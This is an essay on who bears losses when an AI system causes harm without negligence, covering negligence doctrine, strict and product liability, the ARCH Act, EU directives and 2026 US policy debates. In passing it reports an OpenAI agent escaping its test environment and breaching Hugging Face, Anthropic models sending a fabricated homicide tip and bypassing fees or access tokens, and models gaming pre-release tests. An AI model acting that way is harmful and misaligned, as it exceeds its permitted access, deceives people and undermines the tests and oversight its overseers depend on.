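# Who should bear the cost when an AI system causes harm and nobody was negligent

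## When an AI system causes harm and nobody was negligent

Tort law determines when an injured person can make someone else pay for the injury. In the United States, as in most countries, the injured person usually has to show that somebody was careless. But even if a company trains an AI model as carefully as its field expects, and its customers use the model just as carefully, the model can still delete a stranger's records or send money to the wrong account. Under these rules, the stranger then bears the loss. Older fields such as shipping, nuclear power and vaccination have developed other ways to shift or spread such losses, and lawyers are now asking which of them would suit AI.

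The developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is a firm or person that uses an AI system in its own business or service. An outsider is someone the system harms who has no contract with either of them, such as the stranger whose records were deleted.

### The test for care

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, given what that person could have known at the time. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that most tort liability in the United States arises from negligence. Negligence matters more than usual for AI because so little other law applies before harm happens. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of large AI models "anemic" and concludes that, for now, the common law of torts,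 which judges build up case by case, will be the main law governing them.

"Reasonable" needs some content, and American courts often take it from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of her was ashore, and she sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

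B < P × L

Few precautions reduce the probability of harm to zero, so the formula is best used to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent, not with the total expected loss. A reasonable firm would spend $10,000 a year to prevent $50,000 in expected harm, but a court applying the test would not find it negligent for declining to spend $50,000 to prevent $10,000.

Suppose the firm declined and the harm happened anyway. The victim's claim fails, however large the injury, because a claimant in negligence has to prove a breach of the duty of care as well as an injury, and there was no breach. The victim bears the loss because the court has found no ground for making anyone else pay, not because it has decided that the victim ought to. Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this outcome in *The Common Law* (1881), arguing that moving a loss from one person to another takes expensive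 public machinery, which the state should use only when it has some clear benefit in view.

Residual loss is harm that occurs even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Porcaro's examples are handling nuclear waste and blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. American courts make an exception for activities like these and apply strict liability, which requires whoever caused the harm to pay for it even if they weren't careless. They have no settled exception for AI.

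### A failure in figures

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One hundred firms, the deployers, use it. The agent fails in a way that no accepted test would have shown, causing $120 million in losses. Outsiders suffer $80 million, and the deployers suffer the other $40 million, an average of $400,000 each.

The developer has $60 million in assets. It owes $30 million to a secured lender, which has the right to be paid first out of particular assets, and $30 million to its suppliers. The chance of such a failure is one in four in any year, so the expected loss is $30 million a year. The whole industry has revenue of $3 billion a year.

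Suppose the developer could have had a person check the agent's riskier actions before they took effect. This precaution would have cost $40 million a year and cut the expected loss to $10 million.

| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $40 million |
| Expected loss | $30 million | $10 million |
| Total | $30 million | $50 million |

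The precaution would have cost $40 million and saved $20 million, so leaving it out was not negligent, and the developer owes no damages for negligence. If the deployers also behaved as reasonable businesses do, nobody was negligent. The outsiders then bear their $80 million loss, and the deployers bear their $40 million loss unless their contracts with the developer provide otherwise.

Skipping the precaution saves the developer $40 million a year and raises other people's expected losses by $20 million a year. A court counts those losses in full when it asks whether the developer should have spent the money, but if it decides the answer is no, it leaves the losses with the people who suffer them. If the check had cost $15 million a year, the developer would have had to adopt it, but some failures would still get past it, and their victims would have no claim either. If the check worked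 purely by making failures rarer, one would still occur about every twelve years.

A real court would also have much less certain figures than these. The check removes two thirds of the expected loss. If the yearly chance of failure were a little over one in two, the saving would pass $40 million and omitting the check would be negligent. It would also be negligent if the chance stayed at one in four and the loss were more than $240 million. For a kind of failure that nobody has seen before, two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of two.

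### Blameless, unproven, or merely customary

People say "nobody was negligent" of at least three different situations, but it is true of only one, when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Nobody may have been able to know of the danger, or, as in the example, guarding against it may have cost more than it would have saved.

Sometimes nobody appears to have been negligent only because the victim can't prove that somebody was. Suppose the developer in the example had run an unusual test of its own and found the flaw, but a manager shelved the result because a release was due, even though a $10,000 repair would have fixed it. That developer was negligent. But the claimant has the burden of proof, and the test result is on the developer's servers. Unless it surfaces in the lawsuit, the case ends as it would have for a blameless company.

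Courts have long had a way to help victims who cannot prove what went wrong. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse and struck a man walking past. He could not show why it fell, but the judges held that the accident was itself evidence of carelessness, since barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people look after them. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI, adapted from a "malfunction" doctrine in product liability law. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safe performance that people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury with no further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

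That would help victims of hidden carelessness but is not meant to help victims of residual loss, since a jury that believes the developer took reasonable care should still reject the claim. But some juries would wrongly infer carelessness, and a blameless developer would pay. How serious that error is depends on whether one thinks the developer should have paid anyway.

The remaining situation is the firm that did what everyone in its trade does, when everyone in its trade does too little. Judge Hand dealt with this one as well, in the 1932 case of the *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. A working radio receiver would have brought them the weather warning, but tug owners did not generally supply one. Hand held the tugs' owner liable all the same, because a whole trade can lag behind in taking up a useful device, and courts have the last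 word on what care requires. Following accepted practice is thus evidence of care, and it is not proof of care. (Medicine is the traditional exception. There, American courts have mostly let the profession's own practice set the standard.)

Accepted practice among AI developers is new, and the companies have largely set it themselves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models during 2025, and that most such risk management was still voluntary. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed.

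This weakens the defence that an agent passed every accepted test. If everyone in the field knows that the tests miss problems, a claimant can argue that a reasonable developer would not have relied on them alone. The developer in the example can answer that argument only because the one further precaution cost twice what it saved.

### Opaque models and long supply chains

To tell these situations apart, a court needs to know what went wrong, which is often hard to find out with AI. An engineer can trace a failed brake to a cracked part. Ramakrishnan describes a large AI model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. Its developer trains it on much of the text on the internet, then alters it with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more specialised data. No programmer wrote the step that went wrong. The cause might lie in the data, the rewards, the deployer's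 instructions, or some combination of these. If nobody can identify it, the court cannot apply the formula, because it does not know which precaution would have prevented the harm or what that precaution would have cost.

The number of companies involved makes it even harder for the outsider to bring a claim. A developer may rent its computing power from a cloud provider. Another firm builds a product on the model, a bank connects the product to its payment system, and a bank employee types the request. Each of them may have behaved reasonably given what it expected of the others, and each can blame the others. The outsider, who has no contract with any of them and hasn't seen their logs, has to work out whom to sue. Porcaro notes that even with the right defendant in court, judges and juries may have to decipher cutting-edge research to determine what counts as reasonable care.

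Another difficulty is that when a developer investigates a new risk, it creates evidence that the risk was foreseeable, which a future claimant could use against it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability, but concedes that the prospect of tort suits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to check on developers in advance. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since the standard is what a reasonable developer could have known. But a court will find it hard to establish what an investigation would have revealed if nobody carried one out.

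### Two disputed episodes from 2026

Both of the following episodes began inside developers' own tests, so no deployer was involved, and neither did much measurable damage. Even so, they are not easy cases, and neither is an established example of harm without negligence.

In July OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), the agent was undergoing a security test and escaped the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several more public services. The data reportedly involved was fairly harmless, consisting of the answers to a benchmark that tests skill at exploiting software flaws.

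Porcaro offers the OpenAI episode as an example of a risk that care cannot fully remove, but the facts are also what a claimant would plead in an ordinary negligence suit. Porcaro describes an advanced model tested with few safeguards, and a company that did not realise its own agent was responsible until nearly a week afterwards, when Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. A defender of OpenAI could say that the company took a precaution, the closed environment, and that the agent defeated it in a way nobody had anticipated. The late discovery looks harder to defend. Monitoring an agent during a security test is a familiar sort of precaution even if the escape was surprising, and it is difficult to believe that monitoring costs more than it saves.

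The Anthropic episode became public in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. In July an Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* reported that, according to police, the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed several kinds of unintended action, including its model Claude working around a fee or an access token to reach data. The company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world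 impact".

The police, relaying Anthropic's explanation in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), said that the test involved randomly selected websites. A claimant would argue that this was careless, because a developer that runs a model on random live websites can expect it to encounter a form that it shouldn't fill in. The claimant would also argue that a precaution was available, because Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The precaution's downside is harder to judge, because a model that is never tested on the live web will first use it when customers run it. American courts generally refuse to treat a later fix as proof of earlier negligence, for fear of discouraging fixes.

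The May application came before the Hugging Face breach. The 19 in August came after it, and after July 30, when Anthropic reported incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Since a developer is judged by what it could have known at the time, the same act is easier to excuse in May than in August. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had been pressing Anthropic about what it could have known before the July incidents. His office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of the risk, or whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

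Published accounts disagree on other facts. According to The Straits Times, US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the police tip, but according to a White House statement, the company discovered the incidents in late September. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, also reports that Anthropic found them only recently, while reviewing old logs. Failing to notice an incident and failing to report it are different lapses, and preventing them takes different precautions. Kahn attributes the visa forms and the police tip to a single agent, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes the tip to a different model. An outsider who wanted to sue would first have to find out which account is correct.

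Before the question of fault was settled, the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told Anthropic to provide remediation to the affected bodies and to "any harmed Americans". They also told AI companies generally to "remedy any and all harm" from such incidents. Taken literally, this requires companies to remedy harm even when they were not negligent. But Curi and colleagues observed that the statement did not make clear how it would be enforced or what the penalties would be.

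### Who could bear the loss

If the $120 million is not to stay where it fell, someone else has to find the money. The candidates are these:

- The victim, which is the result under negligence law. Outsiders bear $80 million and deployers $40 million, less whatever their own insurance covers.
- The user, meaning the person who gives the system its instructions, who might have to compensate the people those instructions end up harming.
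- The deployer. If the 100 firms had to compensate the outsiders, each would owe $800,000 on average, on top of its own loss.
- The developer, which would face a bill of $120 million with $60 million in assets and $60 million in existing debts.
- The industry, through a compulsory levy or shared insurance. The expected loss of $30 million a year is 1 percent of its revenue.
- Taxpayers, through a public fund or a state guarantee, or through hospitals and welfare payments when nobody else pays.

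## Strict liability for the developer

Kahn illustrates strict liability with the owner of a tiger, who in many places has to compensate anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner took steps to confine it. A similar rule for AI would let the outsiders in the example claim their $80 million from the developer, even though the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

American law has two forms of strict liability that might apply to an AI developer, one for abnormally dangerous activities and one for defective products. Both are narrower than they sound, and the victims' claims in the example would probably fail under either. This is one reason for the recent proposals for new statutes.

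### Abnormally dangerous activities

In 1860 water from an English mill owner's new reservoir broke into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. American courts later applied the idea to activities such as blasting and storing explosives. Many of them take their test from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law compiled by a private body of lawyers and judges. Under its third version, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

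Once a judge rules that strict liability applies, the claimant no longer has to show what the defendant should have done differently, which is a great help when the AI model is opaque. But the claimant still has to prove that the activity caused the harm, and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. A mink farmer in Washington State lost on the second requirement in 1954. Blasting some two miles away had frightened his mother mink into killing their kittens. The court held that strict liability for blasting exists because of the danger from flying debris and shock waves, so it did not cover his loss.

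Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in this category. Developers say models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, and guardrails on a complex system that accepts any input are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains no matter what anyone does. Under Porcaro's version of the rule, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for all of the harm. Porcaro concedes that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and the most likely AI cases involve stolen data and lost money.

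Ramakrishnan sees further obstacles. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to people who sell them. A gun shop, for instance, is not strictly liable for shootings. The requirement that the activity be uncommon will also get harder to meet as more companies in more countries build models with dangerous capabilities.

The outsiders in the example lost records and money, so their claim would probably fail because they suffered no physical harm. If a court waived that requirement, the developer would reply that it only sold the agent and that the 100 deployers were running it. The doctrine fits better when a developer is testing its own agent, as OpenAI was when its agent broke into Hugging Face, because nobody else is carrying on the activity. Even then, a court might refuse to impose strict liability on the ground that ordinary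 care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to hold a chemical company strictly liable for a toxic leak from a railway tank car, because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented it. A claimant relying on this doctrine therefore has to argue that care would not have helped, which is awkward if the claimant is also suing for negligence.

### Defective products

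A company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes, again regardless of how careful the company was. This rule arose partly because someone hurt by an exploding bottle has little chance of finding out what went wrong at the bottling plant. The victim has to prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused the harm. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings.

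A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like one cracked bottle among a million sound ones. The maker is liable for such a defect however careful it was. This rule is unlikely to help with AI because, as Ramakrishnan points out, the flaw in a malfunctioning model usually runs through the entire product line, and courts treat such flaws as questions of design.

Most American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. In the example, the alternative is an agent that waits for a person to approve its riskier actions. That design would cost $40 million a year and save $20 million, so it was not a reasonable alternative, and the agent was not defective. This is the same calculation the court made in the negligence case, with the same result. A claim about warnings would not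 succeed either, because the developer could not have warned of a failure that nobody knew about, and the outsiders would not have seen the warning anyway.

Some states, including California, also let a victim show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits the outsiders much better, because most people would expect an agent not to delete a stranger's records, however much prevention would have cost. Ramakrishnan calls the test arguably the only form of design liability that is really strict. But he adds that where courts have used it, the malfunction was very often itself good evidence of carelessness, so a negligence court could have reached the same result.

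It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, which later agreed to settle. Product liability generally requires somebody to have sold or distributed something, so it would not cover a model that does damage during its developer's own tests or after being stolen.

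A bill before New Jersey's legislature, Assembly Bill A5607, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make a provider liable even if it had exercised all reasonable care, as Giella reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on October 19 and was still there in mid-November. It would fill the gap that negligence law leaves for users, but not for other people a chatbot harms, because the provider's duty is to prevent injury "to a user".

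### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a more ambitious proposal. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for any state to adopt. The bill would avoid the argument about the *Restatement* by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

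The bill applies only to "catastrophic harm", which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose loss would be debilitating for the state
- damage to property of more than $1 billion in total over twelve months

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or build up over a year across all of one developer's models. The infrastructure test has no numerical cutoff, so lawyers would probably dispute it the most.

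The $120 million loss in the example is 12 percent of the ARCH Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage, and it would take nine such failures within a year to pass it. Unless the agent had also disrupted something like a power grid or a payment network, its victims would get nothing from the Act. Deleted records and misdirected payments might not even count as "damage to property." Victims of a $990 million failure would have to prove negligence or a defect, which they would not have to do if the loss were $1.01 billion. The bill would leave victims' other claims intact, so those below the threshold would be no worse off than today, but they would still bear most losses of the kind in the example.

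Above the thresholds, liability is joint and several, meaning that a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the responsible companies. That company can then recover the others' shares, which depend on how much each contributed to the harm. The responsible companies are the frontier developers in the model's "chain of development": whoever trained the base model, whoever substantially modified it, and whoever released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier developer is a company that has used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations on a training run and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. A run of that size probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so the developer in the example, with $60 million in assets, might not count as one.

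The ARCH Act would exempt deployers, cloud providers, resellers, users, universities and firms that build products on somebody else's model from liability under the Act, provided they are independent of the developer. A careless deployer could still be sued for negligence. The exemption is there because, according to the bill's findings, developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test the models. The bill would therefore also void any contract term that requires a customer to reimburse the developer for its liability. A developer could still raise its prices to spread the expected cost over all its customers, but it could not use a contract to make a particular customer pay for a particular disaster.

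A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it. This rule is somewhat less strict than the one for closed models, because a developer could avoid liability by showing that nobody could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. That is close to the argument it would have made in a negligence case.

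### The two European directives

The European Union has had strict liability for products since a 1985 directive. In 2024 it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules. The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. This settles for the EU a question that American courts have left open. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is not part of a commercial activity.

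The victim still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, a standard similar to the consumer test in California. The revised directive makes proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

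But a developer can defend itself by proving that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This development-risk defence may fail even when no accepted test would have revealed the defect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, in a case about the same defence in the 1985 directive, that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not industry practice. A developer therefore loses if an obscure published method would have revealed the flaw, even if no competitor used it. Under the revised directive, the relevant period also lasts as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its agent has to keep up with the research.

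An English case from 2001, decided when England still applied EU law, is less favourable to AI developers. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when the authorities knew that some donated blood was infected but could not tell which. The judge rejected the defence that the defect was undiscoverable, reasoning that a known risk is not undiscoverable even if nobody can find it in a particular bag. AI developers know that their models sometimes do things that testing did not predict. A court that followed this reasoning could hold that the general risk was known and that the defence therefore fails. A court could also treat each new kind of failure as a separate defect, in which case the defence would still be available. The question is not settled for AI, and EU member states have some room to exclude the defence for particular products.

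The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Someone whose family photographs the agent deleted could claim, but a small business that lost its customer records could not, and neither could a person who lost only money. All of the deployers' losses and probably most of the outsiders' $80 million would therefore fall outside the directive.

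The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. As drafted, the directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, but victims would still have had to establish the fault. It therefore would not have helped people harmed by a blameless developer.

The European Parliament argued in October over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. That would close a gap, because product liability begins when a product reaches the market or enters service, and the year's best-known incidents happened during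 tests. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and lets the authorities fine them, and fines do not compensate anybody. The division also runs within Kokalari's group. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute listed Axel Voss, a German member of that group, among those who see gaps in the law. As of late October, the Commission had not made a new proposal.

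### Washington in the autumn of 2026

American politicians agreed in the autumn that AI companies should be liable, but not on what they should be liable for. Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". Bessent called the Hugging Face breach the responsibility of OpenAI's management and said that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, has taken a similar position. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described both men as arguing that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

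Bessent and Sacks oppose a liability shield, but that does not commit them to strict liability. Existing law is mostly negligence law, so their position, intentionally or not, in effect leaves the victim with any loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

Much the same is true of the main proposals in the Senate. In September a group of senators was discussing a federal "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, a phrase from negligence law. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If that override covered liability statutes, no state could adopt the ARCH Act.

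Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This standard is harder on victims because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is worse than negligence and harder to prove. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would impose civil and criminal liability, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

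Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. These third parties are the outsiders in the example, whom most other proposals overlook. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that they were preparing legislation on company liability that could follow when they take over in January.

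None of this has settled how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remains unclear whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Hawley's proposal and Porcaro's version of strict liability would apply to both, while the ARCH Act would make only the developer liable. The developer usually knows more than the user about the model but less about the task. If an agent worked normally until a bank connected it to the wrong accounts, it would be odd to make the developer alone pay.

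### Was the release itself careless?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed case for strict liability. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases examine individual precautions, not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Some AI failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Victims of those failures cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so, in a phrase Ramakrishnan quotes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase."

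Ramakrishnan thinks this gets the law wrong. A court can find that releasing a product was itself careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman struck in the road by a cricket ball, one judge said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI companies that had defended themselves by calling their model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The companies all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that admitted to releasing something it could not control would risk punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

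Ramakrishnan is probably right about the state of the law, but his answer only helps victims of a release that should not have happened. Suppose the agent in the example is worth $100 million a year to its users, net of its costs, and causes $30 million a year in expected losses. Releasing it was reasonable, and no court should find otherwise, but the outsiders still have $80 million in losses and no claim. Weil's argument is strongest for these cases, and it does not depend on whether courts can review the decision to release.

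### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

The older argument for strict liability is that those who profit from an activity should pay for the damage it causes. In 1880 an English judge applied it to a steam traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the owner's profits would not cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes a modern version of this argument, that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

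Ramakrishnan mainly objects that this counts all of an activity's costs but only some of its benefits. Suppose the developer makes $20 million a year before paying for any harm, and people who pay it nothing gain another $25 million a year from the agent, perhaps because it finds security flaws in software that everybody uses. The total benefit is $45 million and the expected loss is $30 million, so the agent is worth having. Under strict liability, however, the developer would lose $10 million a year and shut it down. If the outside benefit were only $5 million, the total would be $25 million and the agent would do more harm than good. The developer should then shut it down, and under strict liability it would, but under negligence the agent would probably survive. Which rule is better therefore depends partly on the size of the benefits that developers cannot charge for, and nobody has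 a good estimate of that.

In reply, Weil proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits separately, with grants, prizes or tax credits. That works in principle, but Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles each request. For example, a model might get questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask need the answer, but a few will use it to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay for every resulting death, however sensible the answer was, it has good reason to make the model refuse nearly everyone. A lump sum from the government would not remove that reason, and no agency could realistically set a subsidy for every kind of question.

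Misuse makes the problem worse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which few people would think right. Supporters could limit the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. The rule would cover the ability to attack a power grid unaided and not the ability to find bugs in simple code, but many abilities fall in between. He thinks a court could sort those only by asking how much risk each one creates and what justifies it, which is what courts already ask in negligence cases. The ARCH Act avoids this difficulty by basing strict liability on the size of the harm, but it excludes everyone whose harm falls below the threshold.

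### Open models and the developers' customers

Strict liability would be hardest on companies that release open weights. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and add the expected cost of accidents to its prices. A company that has published the weights has no record of who is using the model, cannot recall the copies and may not be charging anything. Under the ARCH Act, it would still bear the risk of every copy for five years. Kahn lists the likely effect on open-source AI among the big downsides of strict liability.

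Whether this is a drawback depends on one's view of open models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that they will bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", and someone who shares that view may be glad to see fewer of them. Altman's company sells closed models, so it would also gain from having fewer free competitors. Ramakrishnan stresses that open weights let outside researchers study a model's workings and keep power from concentrating in a few firms. Once many models can mount a cyberattack, one more release may help defenders more than attackers. Strict liability in American states would also do little about models from abroad. The ARCH Act would apply to a foreign developer if the harm occurred in the state, but the victims would have to collect from a company whose assets might all be in China.

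Kahn also suggests that strict liability might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by a law firm's or hospital's use of its model may prefer to offer legal or medical services itself, where it controls the safeguards and keeps all of the revenue. The ARCH Act's ban on indemnities would strengthen this motive, since the developer could no longer ask the customer to share the risk by contract. The developer could still require safeguards as a condition of access, however, and it is unclear how often it would find offering the services itself easier.

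### What the developer in the example could pay

Suppose a state made AI developers strictly liable for all harm, with no thresholds, and the developer in the example had billions of dollars in assets. It would pay an average of $30 million a year. It still would not introduce the human check, which costs twice what it saves. But it would have a reason to look for cheaper safeguards that no claimant would have thought to ask about, because it would keep the savings.

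The developer would add the rest of the cost to its prices. Divided among 100 deployers, $30 million a year comes to $300,000 each. About $100,000 of that covers losses the deployer could expect to suffer, and the other $200,000 covers losses to outsiders, which deployers had not been paying for. The $30 million is only 1 percent of the industry's revenue. So if the developer is solvent and its competitors are under the same rule, strict liability spreads the loss in small amounts among everyone who buys the technology, rather than leaving it with one company.

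The $30 million is an average. Each year the developer has a one-in-four chance of owing $120 million, and otherwise it owes nothing. If it set aside $30 million at the end of every year, it would need four years to save enough, and the chance of at least one failure in those four years is about 68 percent. It would therefore need insurance, though insurers might not sell it that much coverage.

The developer in the example has $60 million in assets and already owes $60 million to other people. Strict liability would give its victims a valid claim for $120 million against a company that cannot pay it. Even if they were paid before every other creditor, which is not how bankruptcy law usually ranks them, they would recover only half. The developer's prices would also not reflect the full risk, because it cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan counts this against strict liability, because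 a company that would be ruined either way gains little by making a disaster smaller. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, while the developer can still pay, in place of the damages it could not pay after a catastrophe.

AI companies can run out of money. Kahn's newsletter of October 13 noted that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. The filing may be unrelated to the lawsuits against the company, but anyone with an unpaid claim against it now has to wait alongside its other creditors.

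Joint and several liability would sometimes help. If the developer in the example had built its agent on a base model from a company worth $10 billion, and the rule applied to both, the victims could collect the full $120 million from the larger company. That company could then ask the developer for its share, but would get very little of it.

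## General average: sharing a deliberate sacrifice

Strict liability requires whoever caused a loss to pay for it, and that company may be unable to. General average, a rule of maritime law, divides a loss among the people whose property it saved. If a crew throws one merchant's cargo overboard to keep a ship from sinking, the shipowner and all the merchants share the loss in proportion to the value each had at stake. ("Average" is a medieval word for a loss, and a general one falls on everybody.) The merchant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But the rule covers only losses inflicted deliberately to prevent worse ones, so it wouldn't compensate a stranger whose records an AI agent deleted by accident.

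### From Roman law to the York-Antwerp Rules

The best-known early statement of the rule is in Justinian's Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing. There, the jurist Paulus credits "the Rhodian law" with the principle that everyone must make up what one person lost for the benefit of all. Historians still dispute whether the Romans took it from Rhodes.

The Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Justinian's Digest* gives the jurists' detailed rules in English. A merchant carrying pearls had to contribute even though the pearls had not weighed the ship down, because contributions depended on the property's value, not on how much it had added to the danger. The shipowner also had to contribute. The merchant who lost goods sued the ship's master, who could then sue the other merchants or hold their goods until they paid. If a passenger was insolvent, the master did not have to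 cover the shortfall, since a sailor could not be expected to investigate everyone's finances.

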